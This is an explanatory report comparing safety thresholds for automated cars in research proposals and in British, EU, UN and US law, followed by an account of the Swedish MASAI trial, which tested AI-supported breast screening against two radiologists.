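Kalra did not conclude that regulators should simply adopt the 10% rule. Kalra told RAND that a crash by even a fairly safe automated car might provoke a reaction that could "grind the industry to a halt", and that the right threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. *The Enemy of Good* also suggests that a middle ground may save the most lives.

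The earlier example shows how likely a backlash would have to be for waiting to save more lives. Suppose a crash soon after launch could lead to a ban for the rest of the 30 years, and that waiting avoids this risk. Early admission would save 380,000 lives without a ban and almost none with one, while waiting would save 180,000. Waiting would save more lives on average only if the chance of a ban were above about 53%. If wide use doesn't speed up improvement, early admission would save at most 220,000 lives, and the threshold would fall to 18%.

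A decades-long ban on all automated cars now looks less likely than it did in 2017. Uber and Cruise both abandoned the business after serious crashes, but Waymo kept growing, so the damage fell mostly on the companies involved. The Autopian's *How Much Safer Do We Need Cars To Be Than Drivers* reports a theory from former Waymo head John Krafcik that Cruise failed because it rushed and set its safety targets too low. That may be part of the reason, but California acted against Cruise after the company left the worst part of a crash out of its account, and a higher safety target would not have prevented that omission.

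No realistic safety margin would prevent shocking crashes for long. If all American driving became ten times as safe, about 4,000 people would still die each year, or 11 a day. Changing Lanes makes a more modest argument for going slowly: opponents are looking for reasons to attack the technology, and a measured pace avoids giving them any.

### Whether regulators should give way to bias

If people blame a machine more than a human for the same crash, a regulator could raise the safety threshold to satisfy them, or could decide that their reaction is a mistake and that no one should die because of it.

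Judges in Rachlinski and Wistrich's experiment were more likely to hold a taxi company at least half responsible when its driver was called Bonnie than when he was called Brad. Nobody would respond by making women pass a harder driving test. The comparison is imperfect because machines, unlike women, have no claim to fairness. But the people human drivers kill while approval of a safer machine is delayed do have a claim, and the prospect of greater public anger at the machine is a weak reason to give their families for the delay.

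Not all of the extra demand is bias, however. Koopman argues that companies are wrong to think education will dispel public fear, since robotaxis have blocked fire engines and driven past stopped school buses. One rough test is whether people would object as strongly to a human who did the same thing. They probably would if a human drove past a stopped school bus, and a regulator should take that objection seriously whatever the average crash rate.

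Some people will also refuse to ride in a car that is only twice as safe as a human driver. That is their right, but their refusal alone doesn't justify regulators keeping the car from everyone else. Surveys of willingness to ride, such as Shariff and colleagues', are therefore more useful for predicting how many customers a robotaxi company will have than for setting a legal minimum for safety.

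So bias could justify a higher bar mainly through the risk of backlash. Regulators should weigh that risk like any other, by how likely a backlash is and how many deaths it would cause. They should also expect the answer to change as attitudes do. Schneier predicts that people will stop treating deaths caused by computers so differently as they get used to them.

### Staged release and other conditions

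Koopman no longer argues for a large margin. On average crash rates, Koopman now says, being no worse than comparable human drivers is good enough, and waiting for further improvement on that measure is no reason to hold the cars back. But the cars must also meet several other requirements, and a good result on one can't make up for failing another. They must:

- avoid crashes as well as a competent commercial driver would
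- not shift substantial risk onto any identifiable group
- have no unresolved defects that would call for a recall
- obey the rules of the road unless there is a good reason not to
- do nothing that could cost a human driver their licence
- conform to industry safety standards
- not make the transport system as a whole more dangerous, for instance by drawing people off trains

These requirements address most of the problems above more directly than a tenfold margin does, but together they could be just as strict. There are eight, including the one for average crash rates. If a safe system had an independent 90% chance of meeting each, it would have only a 43% chance of meeting them all. A carmaker also has little control over the last requirement, since it can't decide how many people stop taking the train.

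Regulators can't know how safe a car is until it has driven a long way, and staged release is a way to deal with this. Koopman and Wagner propose approving cars that can reasonably be expected to be safe, based on thorough testing, sound engineering and a strong safety culture. Data from the road would then be used to reduce the uncertainty. The company would have to investigate near misses as well as crashes, without waiting for a pattern of deaths.

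Road testing can miss rare events. For example, a company that collects 100 million miles of road data has about a 37% chance of not seeing a given kind of event that happens only once every 100 million miles. If there are 100 such kinds, the company will miss about 37 of them, and together those 37 will happen once every 2.7 million miles. A large fleet would meet one nearly every day.

A small first stage limits the damage if the expectation is wrong. Suppose a regulator caps a pilot at 50 million miles and the cars turn out to be twice as deadly as human drivers. At the national death rate, the pilot would cause about half a death more than human driving would. The same cars doing half of all American driving would kill an extra 20,000 people a year. If the cars also have twice as many injury crashes, the full pilot would produce about 380, compared with 190 for human drivers, so the regulator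 would find out well before it ended.

Families for Safe Streets would deploy the cars in stages and require a larger safety margin at each stage. Changing Lanes describes example thresholds of two and four times as safe as human drivers for supervised pilots, and ten times as safe for full commercial use. This answers much of RAND's objection, because the cars can save lives and improve before they meet the final standard.

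Changing Lanes also says that Waymo already meets the tenfold standard, but that is true only of serious crashes, so on a strict reading of the standard Waymo would have to stay in the pilot stage. How much harm that would do depends on how large a pilot can be. Going from five to ten times as safe as human drivers prevents only ten more of every 100 injury crashes, so keeping Waymo's fleet very small until it is ten times as safe would do more harm than good. Second Thoughts' *Human Drivers Will Kill 11 People While You Read This* argues instead that governments should "roll out the red carpet" for any company with a record like Waymo's.

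For staged release to work, regulators need data that companies can't select. *Building Trust Through Transparency* (Fung, Kilander and Shannon, 2026) calls for a new federal safety framework based on transparency. Conner wants mandatory reporting in a standard format, independent investigations of serious incidents, and escalating penalties for repeated traffic violations even when nobody gets hurt. Such rules would have helped with Waymo's construction-zone entries, which could not be seen in a crash rate.

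Compensation can partly address the unfairness to people who never agreed to the risk. Families for Safe Streets wants a fund that the whole industry pays into to compensate victims automatically, up to a set limit, without requiring them to prove fault. Changing Lanes supports automatic payment but objects that a fund based on market share would make the safest companies pay for the crashes of the least safe. It would rather make each company responsible for its own crashes and require it to carry insurance, as airlines do. A company with dangerous cars would then pay higher premiums, giving it a reason to improve even after meeting the legal threshold.

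## The thresholds written into driving law

RAND, Koopman and Families for Safe Streets can only recommend a threshold. Legislators can impose one, and the British Parliament did so in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which governs how a car gets permission to drive itself with nobody watching the road. Before anyone can authorise such a car, the Secretary of State for Transport has to produce a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim at two results:

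- authorised cars are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers"
- road safety in Great Britain is better with the cars than it would be without them

The second of these is a positive risk balance. The lawyer Brian Wong noted in Van Fleet World's *Self-driving vehicles to be on British roads by 2026* that Parliament added the first while the Bill was going through.

### When the two aims conflict

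Suppose average drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles, and careful and competent drivers have 2. (Both numbers are invented.) A robotaxi with 3 would make the roads safer if it replaced average drivers mile for mile, but it would be more dangerous than a careful and competent driver. The same is true of RAND's hypothetical car, which is 10% safer than average and so would have 3.6.

The conflict can also go the other way. A robotaxi with 2 crashes per million miles is as safe as a careful driver. But it may travel empty between passengers and draw some of them from trains. If it therefore drives 2.5 miles for every human mile it replaces, it has 5 crashes for every 4 that humans would have had.

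The Act joins the two aims with "and". Each robotaxi meets only one, so neither satisfies the Act. The first aim will probably matter more in practice, because officials can test a car's driving before launch but can't know how many people will switch from the train.

The second aim gets stricter as human driving improves. In January 2026 the government set a target of cutting deaths and serious injuries on the roads by 65% by 2035. If human driving became that much safer, it would cause 35 deaths and serious injuries for every 100 it causes today. A robotaxi that stayed twice as safe as today's average driver would cause 50.

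Under the Act's first section, the minister must have "particular regard" to the principles when deciding whether a car can drive itself "to an acceptably safe standard", so neither aim is a test that a particular car passes or fails. The car must also have an "acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". The word "acceptably" leaves the minister a lot of discretion.

### What a careful and competent driver does

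British criminal law already judges motorists against a competent and careful driver. A motorist who falls below that standard commits careless driving, and one who falls far below it commits dangerous driving. Courts apply the standard to one instance of driving at a time, so they have never needed to know how often a competent and careful driver crashes.

The government has kept to that approach. The Department for Transport's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026), published on June 17, contains a draft of the statement with ten principles, mostly about behaviour. A self-driving car should obey traffic law, keep control, anticipate hazards, adapt to the road and weather, and behave predictably. It should also interact safely with other road users and with the emergency services, and stay within the limits of its design. The other two concern safety for every group of road users and suitability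 for the territory where the car operates.

The department reasons that cars which behave like careful drivers will be as safe as careful drivers, and that the roads will therefore become safer. This is plausible, but a car might drive perfectly in every test and still have a rare fault that nobody tested for. Waymo's cars had an excellent crash record on surface streets, but they entered construction zones, which led California to bar the company from its freeways.

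One respondent to a 2025 call for evidence and one participant in a public workshop suggested a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department rejected this because a small British fleet could not produce enough data, crash rates differ between types of road, some police records are unreliable, and collision figures arrive only after the minister has authorised the car. The first problem is severe because Britain has only roughly 0.5 road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. To show with 95% confidence that it was no deadlier than average, a fleet would have to drive about 600 million miles without a death, more than twice the distance in Waymo's published record.

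These are good reasons not to require a crash rate before launch, but they are weaker after it. The minister must report every year on how well the cars are meeting the Act's two aims, and will need some way to measure that. ITS UK, a transport technology association, supports the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) but asks for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements.

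Under the tenth principle, a company that compares its cars with humans should use data representing British drivers "who are unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules", in comparable places. Waymo's benchmark of all drivers in American cities would not qualify, and nobody has mileage figures for careful drivers alone. So companies will probably have to use computer models of a good driver, or have examiners judge the car's driving.

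The phrase "careful and competent driver" could also mean quite different levels of skill. The department describes a Dutch proposal for assessing cars that steer themselves within a lane, which defines such a driver as somebody good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Participants in British workshops suggested the advanced driving exam as a benchmark. Both standards are well above the ordinary driving test, so a regulator could raise or lower the threshold a long way without changing the wording of the law.

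### The case for a stricter comparator

Before the Act, the law reform bodies for England and Wales and for Scotland considered requiring self-driving cars to be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes a crash, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who responded to their consultation agreed that the cars should be safer than human drivers in general but disagreed about which standard to use. The law reform bodies left the choice to ministers. When the previous government proposed "competent and careful", 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

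People who wanted a higher standard told the department in 2025 that careful and competent driving isn't a high standard even for humans, and is an unambitious one for machines with better sensors. They also thought it might reduce public support for the cars. Research by DG Cities provides some evidence for their view, finding that a higher standard could significantly increase support, although safety was not a priority for many of the people surveyed.

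Opponents replied that a higher standard would delay the cars and their safety benefits. Companies called it unrealistic and impossible to measure, and pointed out that it would not match the international rules. One respondent worried that human drivers might become more aggressive around very cautious cars.

The department chose a standard "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, which it describes as a minimum. Its argument that nobody has defined a higher standard is not very strong, since it also found no clear definition of "careful and competent". The standard of a driver who never causes a crash is at least as clear. Waymo may already meet it, because by the earlier rough estimate its cars have had fewer injury crashes than such a driver would have had.

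The argument about delay is better, because a newer company's cars might be safe enough to save lives without being as safe as Waymo's. A large margin is also less necessary when the car is compared with a careful driver. In the invented example, a car that only equals careful drivers is already twice as safe as average drivers.

The draft does offer some protection against shifting risk from one group to another, saying that self-driving cars should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". This is looser than the "never worse" rule that Families for Safe Streets proposed, because it seems to permit a proportionate increase. The department does not explain how large that increase could be.

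The consultation closed on September 9, 2026, and the system should be fully in place in the second half of 2027, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). Both Houses of Parliament must approve the final statement, and the minister can't authorise any car until it takes effect. Later revisions take effect after 40 days unless either House objects, so a future minister could raise the standard, or lower it as far as the Act's two aims permit, without winning a vote.

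### Who authorises, investigates and pays

A car first needs type approval, which covers its technical safety and its maker's processes. The Secretary of State then decides whether it can drive itself safely and legally. A company, called an authorised self-driving entity, must be responsible for keeping each authorised car up to that standard. If nobody on board is expected to take over, a licensed operator must also handle jobs such as maintenance and breakdowns, as the Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* explains.

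A robotaxi service in London also needs the consent of the local licensing authority, as do other services that resemble taxis. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) discusses criteria for consent, including road danger, congestion, accessibility and interaction with emergency services. The authority could therefore refuse consent to a company that meets the national safety test, for reasons such as congestion.

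Specialist inspectors can investigate the causes of an incident, but it is not their job to assign blame or liability. The minister can suspend or withdraw an authorisation. The Act makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information or give false information about safety. This would cover conduct like Cruise's omission of the dragging if the other conditions of the offence were met.

A separate 2018 law governs compensation. If a car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The victim doesn't have to prove that the software was defective or that a careful driver would have done better. Britain uses the comparison with a careful driver to decide whether a car may operate, but that comparison is mostly irrelevant to the victim's claim.

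### Positive risk balance in Germany and the European Union

In 2017, seven years before the British Act, a German ethics commission appointed by the transport minister published 20 rules for automated driving. Under the second rule, authorities should license automated systems only if they promise at least a reduction in harm compared with human driving, or "a positive balance of risks". The commission accepted that some unavoidable risk would remain.

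This was advice rather than law, and it was quite permissive. It set no margin, so a car 1% safer than human drivers would qualify, and the word "promise" suggests that a reasonable forecast would be enough. But the same rule puts protecting individuals ahead of total benefit. These aims can conflict, as in Koopman's imaginary country, where total deaths fall by three-quarters but all the remaining victims are children.

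The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets a binding rule that is slightly weaker. It requires fully automated vehicles to be free of "unreasonable risk", which it defines as more overall risk than a manually driven vehicle poses in comparable services and situations. Equal risk is therefore acceptable, whereas the German commission wanted a reduction. The European rule also compares vehicles doing similar work, so it does not account for extra traffic the new vehicles might create.

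The regulation covers automated parking and vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or along a fixed route. Manufacturers set their own "acceptance criteria", the level of remaining risk they aim for. They must take into account any available information on accidents, the performance of carefully driven vehicles and the state of the technology. A footnote gives the example of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one every 10 million hours, based on European accidents involving buses, coaches, trucks and cars.

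The footnote calls this figure "indicative". It is not a legal limit, and manufacturers may use other measures if they can show that their vehicles pose no unreasonable risk. The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety organisation, objected to the draft regulation, arguing that regulators should set acceptable safety levels and manufacturers should prove that they meet them. The final text still leaves the criteria to manufacturers, although an approval authority has to assess their case.

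*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules in March 2026, mainly to let manufacturers sell vehicles with automated parking in unlimited numbers, but did not change the footnote. Other fully automated vehicles are still limited to 1,500 registrations per type each year under the small-series scheme.

### Some European tests demand more than a human could do

The regulation also contains detailed driving tests, and some of these are stricter than its general rule. One concerns another vehicle that cuts in ahead. If the two vehicles would collide in *t* seconds at their current speeds, the automated vehicle must avoid the collision whenever *t* is greater than

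*v*/(2*b*) + *r* + *s*/2

where *v* is the difference in speed, *b* is the braking rate, *r* is the delay before braking begins and *s* is the time the brakes take to reach full force. For a vehicle whose occupants wear seat belts, the regulation sets *b* at 6 metres per second squared, *r* at 0.1 seconds and *s* at 0.3 seconds. When the difference in speed is 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid any collision that is more than 1.64 seconds away.

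Elsewhere, the regulation assumes a reaction time of 1.5 seconds for approaching traffic. A human who took that long to react, with the same brakes, would need about 3 seconds. The test applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in, but even a human who began reacting 0.72 seconds before the cut-in would be too late. Manufacturers may depart from these parameters if they document their reasons and show that the vehicle is still free of unreasonable risk.

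So a vehicle that is only as safe as a human on average may still have to brake far sooner than a human could. This seems sensible, since reacting fast is easy for a machine, and Marco Conner objected that the human benchmark lets manufacturers neglect such easy improvements.

But specific rules can't anticipate everything. Under the European rule, a vehicle that has been in a collision must aim to stop and reach a low-risk position in the safest possible place. Cruise's car dragged the injured woman along the street while its software was moving it out of traffic for much the same reason. The European rule also forbids the vehicle to resume normal driving, though, until its own checks or an operator confirm that it is safe.

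### Deaths per mile and deaths per hour

American death rates are usually per mile, so comparing them with the European figure requires an average speed:

deaths per hour = deaths per mile × miles per hour

Early federal estimates put American road deaths in 2025 at about 1.1 per 100 million miles, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. At an average of 30 mph, that is 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. A vehicle that met the European figure at that speed would be 3.3 times as safe as American traffic, with 70% fewer deaths.

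The answer changes in direct proportion to the speed:

| Assumed average speed | American deaths per 10 million hours | Deaths per 100 million miles that the European figure permits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 1.1 | 1.00 |
| 20 mph | 2.2 | 0.50 |
| 30 mph | 3.3 | 0.33 |
| 40 mph | 4.4 | 0.25 |
| 60 mph | 6.6 | 0.17 |

The European figure is one death per 10 million hours, so the middle column also shows how many times as safe as American traffic a vehicle would have to be. A regulator who assumed 10 mph would conclude that the vehicle has to be barely safer than American traffic, while one who assumed 40 mph would conclude that it has to be four to five times as safe, the level people seemed to want in surveys.

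The table applies one national death rate at every speed. Deaths per mile differ between city streets, country roads and freeways, so a better comparison would use the death rate and average speed of the roads where the vehicle will operate. The comparison also depends on the country. At 30 mph, Britain's death rate works out at about 1.5 deaths per 10 million hours, so a vehicle that met the European figure would be only 1.5 times as safe as British traffic.

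Counting by the hour also favours slow vehicles. If two shuttles have the same number of deaths per mile but one travels at half the speed, the slower one takes twice as long to cover each mile and so has half as many deaths per hour. It looks twice as safe, although passengers on the same route run the same risk in either. Deaths per mile is usually the better measure for transport, because people travel to cover a distance.

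No manufacturer could show by driving before launch that it met the European figure, because 95% confidence would require 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles, the yearly limit for a single vehicle type under the small-series scheme, would need about five and a half years to drive that long if each vehicle drove ten hours a day. The figure is more useful as a design target, which engineers can divide among possible causes of death and check with simulations and tests.

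### The United Nations regulation

Countries have also been working on common rules, so that a manufacturer doesn't need a different safety case for each market. In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards approved a regulation on automated driving systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the regulation had support from major markets including China, the European Union, Japan, Britain and the United States.

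The regulation's benchmark is nearly the same as Britain's. In a passage quoted by the Department for Transport, it requires "as a general concept" safety at least equal to that of "a competent and careful human driver". Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, provide evidence from simulations, track tests and real roads, and keep monitoring their vehicles after launch.

The regulation isn't in force yet. The United Nations (2026) formally notified governments of it on July 30, as draft Regulation No. 185. It will take effect six months later, around the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object.

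Manufacturers will have considerable freedom in interpreting the careful-driver standard. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, proposed guidance would let them compare a system with a model of a reference driver, assess its behaviour, or combine the two, with no approach presumed to be better. They would have to explain their choice and account for national differences. Two manufacturers could then use quite different evidence to claim that their systems match a careful driver, and a regulator might struggle to tell which system was safer.

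Governments are still working out how to apply the rules, and even a strict requirement offers little protection if nobody has to assess whether it is met. A British paper from September 2026, listed on the vehicle regulation website GlobalAutoRegs, found that some requirements had no matching assessment method and some assessment methods had no matching requirement.

### The United States

No U.S. federal rule requires a self-driving car to reach a certain level of safety before a company deploys it. Manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, which mostly concern equipment and protection in a crash. NHTSA can require a recall if it finds a safety defect, but it doesn't test how well the software drives before deployment.

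The government is loosening some equipment standards. It has proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for cars with higher levels of automation, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. A car that never has a human driver has no obvious use for a brake pedal, so removing the pedal needn't make the car more dangerous.

Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on work zones and on the safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe. The public can comment until July 31, 2027, so the final version is unlikely to appear before then.

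The UN regulation won't fill the gap automatically. The United States takes part in a parallel agreement, under which the UN can establish a similar "global technical regulation". Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that each country must then put it into effect through its own regulatory process.

States decide whether driverless cars may use their roads. California requires permits and a minimum number of test miles, but it doesn't require the cars to have a lower crash rate than humans, so it relies heavily on its power to restrict them later.

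### How much safer the laws require a car to be

| Choice | Britain | European Union | UN regulation | US federal rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparator | Careful and competent drivers, and British roads without the cars | Manually driven vehicles in comparable services | A competent and careful driver | None |
| Outcome measure | Driving behaviour before launch, road safety afterwards | Overall risk, with deaths per hour as one option | Chosen by the manufacturer in its safety case | Safety defects and breaches of equipment standards |
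| Margin | At least equal to careful drivers, with better road safety overall | No increase in risk | At least equal | None |
| Standard of proof | The minister's judgment | The approval authority's assessment | The approval authority's assessment | The manufacturer's own certification |
| Withdrawal rule | The minister can suspend or withdraw authorisation | The authority can withdraw approval | The authority can withdraw approval | NHTSA can require a recall |

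None of these laws requires a car to be several times as safe as the human driver it is compared with, and none sets a level of statistical confidence for the comparison. Lawmakers in Britain and at the UN have set a higher standard by comparing the car with a careful driver rather than an average one. How much higher depends on how much safer careful drivers are, which is unknown. If they have half as many crashes as average drivers, a car that matches them is twice as safe as average. If they have a fifth as many, it is five times as safe, which is roughly what people asked for in the surveys.

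## Breast screening: AI tested against two radiologists

Medical researchers can test AI more easily than robotaxi regulators can, because they can randomly assign patients to doctors working with or without it. Nobody can put a robotaxi and a human driver through the same traffic, so regulators have to argue about benchmarks. A Swedish trial used random assignment to test AI in breast screening with about 106,000 women.

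### One radiologist instead of two

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, because one sometimes sees what the other overlooked. If a case is hard to judge, two radiologists can decide together whether to recall the woman for more tests. By one estimate, the second reading finds 0.44 more cancers for every 1,000 women screened, or one for every 2,300 extra readings. Many countries are short of breast radiologists.

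The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) used AI to choose which mammograms a second radiologist would read. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. Software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious spots on images that scored 8 or more, which radiologists saw only after reading the image without the marks. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every image without AI. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's images they would read.

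About 7% of the women in the AI group scored 10, so more than nine in ten had one reader instead of two. In an early analysis of the first 80,000 participants, screening found cancer in one in 14 women who scored 10 and about one in 5,000 who scored 7 or less.

### Counting missed cancers

Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom screening detects. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it correctly clears. Researchers can't tell straight away how many cancers they have missed, so they wait for interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years. Some of these grow too fast for any reader to catch, but 20% to 30% show highly suspicious signs on the earlier mammogram. The calculation is

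sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers.

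| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Sensitivity was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI, a difference unlikely to be due to chance alone. False alarms hardly changed, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. Interval cancers were 12% less common, but that difference of 11 cases could easily be due to chance.

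The sensitivity figure somewhat overstates the benefit of AI. Since the researchers formed the groups at random, both should have had about the same number of cancers. Yet ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives totals of 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Some of that gap may be due to chance. The rest would be cancers that AI helped radiologists find long before they would otherwise have been found, perhaps including some that would never have caused harm. Each of these detections raises sensitivity, whether or not it helped the woman. If AI had led to the same 76 extra detections but prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to 78.4%.

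Finding harmless cancers is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to needless treatment. Hernström and colleagues' data are fairly reassuring about this. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue. But the lowest-grade in situ cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless, did not increase.

### How the non-inferiority test worked

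Before the trial, the researchers decided that AI-supported reading could lead to at most 20% more interval cancers than double reading. Let

*R* = interval cancer rate with AI / interval cancer rate with two radiologists

The method counts as non-inferior if the whole 95% range for *R* lies below 1.2. It passed, with a result of 0.88 and a range of 0.65 to 1.18. To count as superior, it needed an interval cancer rate that was "statistically and clinically significantly lower", according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)*. It did not meet that standard, because the range includes 1. The data are compatible with AI preventing about a third of interval cancers, and also with AI causing radiologists to miss enough cancers to raise the number by 18%.

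AI passed narrowly. Two more interval cancers in the AI group would have raised the top of the range to about 1.21, enough to fail. Because interval cancers are so rare, a method exactly as good as two radiologists would have had only about a one-in-four chance of passing. The margin was lenient, but the standard of proof was strict enough that AI could pass only if its group had fewer interval cancers than the other group.

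A margin of 20% seems strange next to the debate about cars. It would allow a method only 0.83 times as safe as the existing one, and nobody proposes saving the cost of drivers by letting robotaxis injure 20% more people than human drivers do. Lång and colleagues chose the margin by weighing interval cancers against the radiologists' workload.

The trial's figures show roughly what trade-off this implies. At the limit of the margin, the AI group would have had about 19 more interval cancers. It needed 48,444 fewer readings, so radiologists would have saved about 2,600 readings for each additional interval cancer. At 50 readings an hour, the speed Lång and colleagues assume, that is about 50 hours of work. Double reading already costs about 2,300 readings, or 45 hours, for each extra cancer it finds. The margin therefore puts much the same value on a radiologist's time as screening programmes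 already do. (The comparison is loose, because not every cancer a second reader finds would otherwise have become an interval cancer.)

So a hospital can have good reason to adopt a method that nobody has shown to be better at preventing interval cancers. The method brings a separate benefit, so the trial only has to rule out that it is unacceptably worse at preventing them.

The trial also had a withdrawal rule, which allowed the researchers to stop it after 80,000 women if screening with AI was finding only 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with the usual 5. That threshold was very low, since reaching it would have meant missing two-fifths of the cancers that screening normally finds. Screening with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women.

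### What the trial did not test

A radiologist read every image in MASAI and had the final say on recalls. Radiologists were told to recall the women AI placed in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of them. Jessie Gommers told ecancer that the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI". Pressure to let AI clear low-scoring examinations with no clinician involved is likely, because radiologists read about 30,000 of them in the early analysis and found six cancers. That change would need its own evidence.

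The trial didn't measure deaths either. Earlier detection usually improves a patient's outlook, and the AI group had fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types (43 versus 59). These numbers are small, though, and two years is too short to see an effect on survival.

All the reading took place at one Swedish centre, with one make of mammography machine, one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists. The researchers did not record race or ethnicity. The results may not carry over to the United States, where, as the cardiologist Eric Topol points out, screening relies on a single radiologist, so AI has no second reading to save. Evidence from Denmark is encouraging but weaker. According to RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*, cancer detection in the Copenhagen area rose from 0.70% to 0.82% after screening began using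 AI, and false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. That study compared different periods, so other changes may have contributed.

Software updates are a problem here, as they are for robotaxis. MASAI tested version 1.7.0 of Transpara, and hospitals may soon be using a different version. Lång and colleagues plan to store the trial's mammograms so that researchers can run newer versions on them and compare the scores with the known outcomes. Robotaxi companies can't replay their past miles as easily. But tests on stored mammograms can't show how radiologists would react to a new version's scores.

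### Error rates that people say they would accept

*Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey that asked the staff of a Copenhagen radiology department what error rates they would accept from humans and AI reporting on knee osteoarthritis. On average, they would accept 11.3% for humans and 6.8% for AI, which is about 40% lower.

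This was a quick phone poll of people at a morning meeting, including secretaries, about a condition that isn't life-threatening. They may also have been sceptical because the department's new AI had misclassified its first patient. The researchers analysed 44 answers and excluded one from somebody who would accept errors in 30% of cases from humans and 80% from AI. Including that answer would raise the averages to 11.7% for humans and 8.4% for AI. An earlier test had put this AI's error rate at 13%, which is higher than the staff would accept from AI. Human error rates on the same task are 10% to 14%, so many humans would also fail to meet the standard the staff set for them.

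Swedish respondents were more demanding. In *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026) sent questionnaires to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 members of the public; 45% of the physicians and 31% of the public replied. In one scenario, a nurse assessing people with chest pain misses 16 of 100 emergencies. Physicians would accept an AI that missed 5, while the public would not accept any misses.

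Both groups also wanted fewer needless referrals than the nurse made, 50 rather than 66 for every 100 people who did not need one. Reducing both kinds of error is much harder than reducing one. Rasmus Arvidsson told the University of Gothenburg for *AI must outperform physicians* that anyone can build an AI that never misses a disease: "just make it say that everyone is sick".

The table compares these demands with MASAI, counting interval cancers as its errors.

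| Standard or result | Errors for every 100 by humans | Times as safe |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI's margin | 120 | 0.83 |
| MASAI's result | 88 | 1.14 |
| Danish radiology staff | 60 | 1.7 |
| Swedish physicians, chest pain | 31 | 3.2 |
| Swedish public, chest pain | 0 | No finite number |

MASAI's result falls short of what any of these groups asked for. But the surveys were about other conditions and about an AI's own errors, whereas MASAI measured the errors of radiologists using one.

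Some clinicians would also hold AI to a stricter standard. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a survey of Australian dermatologists, 30.3% said an AI's error rate must match that of the best-performing dermatologist. Patients may care less about who does the reading. *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions* reports that people with this eye condition cared most about the error rate and having a second check, and hardly minded whether the checker was a human or an AI. If women at breast screening feel the same way, they may find one radiologist supported by AI acceptable.

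### How screening authorities have responded

Some Swedish regions decided to introduce AI-supported mammography before the main result was published. In May 2025, eight months before Gommers and colleagues published the interval cancer figures, Sjödin (2025) listed Skåne, Värmland and Halland among the regions that would introduce it. Many regions had started using it by the time of the final results, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. These early adopters had good evidence that AI increased detection, but did not yet know whether fewer second readings would mean more interval cancers.

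*Italy issues guidelines on how to use breast AI*, from AuntMinnieEurope, reports that ten Italian scientific societies have recommended much the same system, in which AI decides whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram. Norway was more cautious, and Norwegian researchers are running their own study. *Bruk av kunstig intelligens ved mammografi* (2025), in the Norwegian medical association's journal, notes that the two countries differ in which women they screen, how often they screen them and how many they recall.

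The UK National Screening Committee (2023) sought more evidence by inviting researchers to lead a new study. ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025) describes a trial called EDITH, which planned to enrol 660,000 women, starting in May 2026. The trial compares standard double reading with two alternatives. In one, AI replaces the second reader, and in the other, it sorts the images much as it did in MASAI. At least one human reads every image in all three groups.

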